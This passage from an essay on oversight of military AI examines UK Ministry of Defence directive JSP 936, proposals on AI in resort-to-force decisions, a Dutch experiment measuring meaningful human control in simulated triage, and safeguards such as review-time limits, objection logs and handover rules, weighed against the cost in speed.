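Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive, is stricter about roles. Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The organisation's board must send a senior civil servant a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The leaders of medium- and high-risk projects must report them to the senior officer, and large projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand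 and accept the risk.

The directive also requires evidence that a system meets its performance targets, and stronger evidence where failure would be worse. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Ministers must approve some riskier projects.

One weakness is that the level of approval depends on *residual* risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a project assumes that one safeguard, the officer's review, will catch half of the software's 100 wrong labels, leaving 50. If tired officers catch only a tenth, 90 remain, and someone too junior may have approved the project. An audit with planted entries would expose this. Another weakness is that staff *must* appoint the senior officer but only *should* identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator.

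*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) collects recommendations from an Australian-funded project on decisions to go to war. The law professor Ashley Deeks advises governments not to replace people with machines that are no more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Deeks also recommends open reviews after AI errors, contracts that let the buyer see a system's training data and limits, and tests of how allies' systems interact, both as partners and as opponents.

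Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams want trained experts to assess the risks and to name in advance the events that would require a new assessment. For the target list, these might include a model update, a new enemy or a doubling of the daily pace. Benjamin Zala wants risk assessments to cover early-warning intelligence as well as nuclear launch orders. He would also let commanders use AI-assisted warnings only for certain purposes, such as calculating how to evade an incoming attack.

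Deeks's accuracy rule works for a system that detects incoming missiles, because testers can count its mistakes. The rule is much harder to apply to software that predicts an invasion, because a government has few past cases to test it on. Naming the events that trigger a new assessment is more practical, and would also have helped with the slow drift in how the US Army used Patriot.

### The Dutch triage experiment

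Much of this guidance asks for meaningful human control, which is hard to enforce without a way to measure it. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to measure it in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. They ran their experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to ration care for Covid-19 patients.

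Twenty-one people with no medical background played a doctor who had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, a ward or home. They had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and patients kept arriving. Everyone worked alone first, and then with an AI agent in three arrangements, in random order:

- *Advice*: the agent gave statistics and a recommendation, and the person decided.
- *Sharing*: the person gave some of the patients to the agent. It alerted the person when a shortage of beds forced it to give a patient less care than it had chosen, and handed back patients whose priority scores were close together.
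- *Delegation*: the agent decided every case, using the official guidelines and the person's own values, which it took from a questionnaire.

The researchers measured control in three ways. They asked participants how much control they felt and how content they were with a sample of the decisions. They counted how many decisions followed the triage guidelines, as judged by an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience. And they checked whether decisions matched the participant's stated views on whether age, sex, marital status and profession should matter.

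Only 54% of decisions followed the guidelines overall, partly because there were too few beds. Sharing did best, followed by advice, while delegation did not differ significantly from working alone. More simulated patients survived with advice and sharing than with delegation. Participants felt less moral strain under delegation but liked it less.

Participants' ratings of how much control they had felt did not differ significantly between the arrangements, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a real difference. Still, an army that only asked its officers whether they felt in control might not notice that decisions followed the rules much less often under one arrangement than another. The check on personal values failed because participants' stated values did not predict their decisions even when they worked alone.

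Everyone worked alone in the first round, so the gains over working alone may come partly from practice. The nurse judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free, so a participant who sensibly saved a bed for someone sicker could lose marks. The agent followed a simple scoring formula, and a better agent might do well under delegation.

The comparison between sharing and delegation is more informative, because the order was random and the agent used the same formula in both. The agent did better when people chose its cases and it returned the doubtful ones. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' tentative finding that teams gain from some division of labour.

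### Changes to the daily work

**Training.** Officers who practise with the software can learn where it fails, and practising without it keeps up the skills they need when it fails. The West Point cadets' results are encouraging but do not prove that training works, and there is little direct evidence on how much manual practice a targeting officer needs. The National Academies committee says good teams can perform roles beyond any one member's skills, which is a reason to train the crew together as well as individually. This training does not slow a strike, but one day a month without the software would take about a twentieth of the crew's working time.

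**Independent second sources** can catch mistakes that the person and the machine share, such as those caused by an outdated register. The arithmetic of shared errors and the Minab strike are both strong reasons to use them, although a good decoy can look real in several sources at once. Checking a public map takes a few minutes, while a new drone flight can take hours, so a staff should save the slower checks for old records and buildings close to civilians.

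**Limits on tempo.** A minimum review time protects officers from quotas they cannot meet carefully. The experiments on time pressure described earlier had mixed results, and none tested reviews lasting several minutes. A minimum time also reduces the number of targets each officer can review. At five minutes per target, ten officers working 12 hours each can review 1,440 targets a day, so reviewing the 5,000 that Maven can process would take about 35 officers. A minimum time does not ensure that officers use it well, so they also need something to check.

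Junior staff may keep quiet about their doubts, and unrecorded objections are easy to ignore. A simple rule would let anyone in the room log an objection and require the commander to answer it before the strike. JSP 936 calls for a culture where people of any rank feel safe to raise problems with AI. The evidence comes mostly from cases and interviews, and I know of no trial showing that logging objections changes decisions.

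If staff objected to 5% of 1,000 targets and each discussion took ten minutes, the discussions would take a little over eight hours in total. Commanders should also have to explain a sample of approvals, or the log will make objecting more work than agreeing.

**Handover rules.** When work moves between a person and a machine, each may act as if the other has it. The National Academies' *Conclusions* call for people and AI to keep a shared picture of each other's tasks as assignments change. The European Defence Agency's drone operator may not know which mode her drone is in or what it requires of her, and the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" had much the same problem. A rule might require the software to announce that it has lost the video, freeze the affected entries and name the officer who now has them. The officer would then have to confirm. The TNO experiment gives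 some support for handing back doubtful cases, but it did not test that rule separately. Confirming takes seconds, but getting a feel for the situation can take much longer, which is why the plant operators came in up to half an hour early.

### Cognitive fit

Most of these measures assume that somebody can eventually find out whether the software was right. Pfaff argues that this is true of only some military questions. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a "puzzle", which has a right answer that more data can help to find. What the enemy intends is a "mystery", with no answer that anyone can check in advance. Even the outcome may not show whether the software was right, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a meaningless correlation can succeed.

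For mysteries, he thinks armies should judge the *cognitive fit* between the whole human-machine system and its surroundings. He proposes three tests, which a staff would repeat with each decision:

- *Representation*: does the system pick up the relevant information and present it clearly, without overloading people?
- *Inference*: does it produce plausible explanations that suit the context and help people decide what to do?
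- *Adaptation*: does it support timely decisions, and does feedback lead people to revise their picture of the situation?

Suppose the software predicts an attack from the north because enemy lorries are gathering there. The staff would ask whether it also shows the quiet roads in the south, whether a planned withdrawal would explain the lorries equally well, and what they should see tomorrow if the prediction is right. If they see something else, they should reconsider the whole explanation as well as the date of the attack.

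This is a better way to question a forecast than asking how accurate the model was last year. It also accounts for the danger that a very reliable system can make people inattentive. But Pfaff offers an argument without trial data or a scale for buyers to compare systems. Adaptation also depends on feedback, which is often missing in war. A staff could find an explanation plausible and coherent at every step and still be wrong, as the reviewers at Minab were about the school.

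Pfaff compares successful adaptation to that of a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. That standard may be fair for a force choosing between plans, but it is a poor one for target identification, where an error harms the people in the wrong building. Reliability should remain the main test for puzzles, such as whether a building is a school.

### The objection that slower forces lose

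Nearly every safeguard takes time, and an enemy may not wait. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that armed forces still use too many people for tasks that technology does better and faster. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who thinks that insisting on fully safe and reliable technology is timid and sacrifices performance.

The objection holds for some tasks. A crew with a missile coming towards it has no time for discussion, and the drone operator would lose more drones if she had to keep control to the end. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes. In these cases, delay can kill the people the safeguards are supposed to protect.

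The case for acting quickly is much weaker for fixed targets. The school at Minab had stood in the same place for years and would not have moved during a day's delay. Delay could still lose a force the element of surprise, but the force can do most of this checking before a war starts and afterwards look only for changes.

Software also saves time that a staff can spend on checking. In the Air Force's planning experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce what the best tool produced in less than one. If a staff spent ten minutes checking each of the tool's plans, it would still finish in little more than half the time. A force that skips the checks may stay ahead in the number of strikes, but some of its missiles will hit bakeries mistaken for depots, while the real depots keep working. Pfaff similarly argues that an advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, which is not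 the same as deciding faster.

Speed matters more in some decisions than in others, even within a single war, so one limit for every unit would be a mistake. Commanders could set the limits beforehand for each kind of target, allowing automatic fire against incoming missiles and requiring a full review for buildings. They would sometimes need to waive a limit, for instance if a depot was about to supply an attack. A named general should have to approve each waiver and record the reason, so that an officer at a screen does not have to choose between the rule and the colonel's quota.
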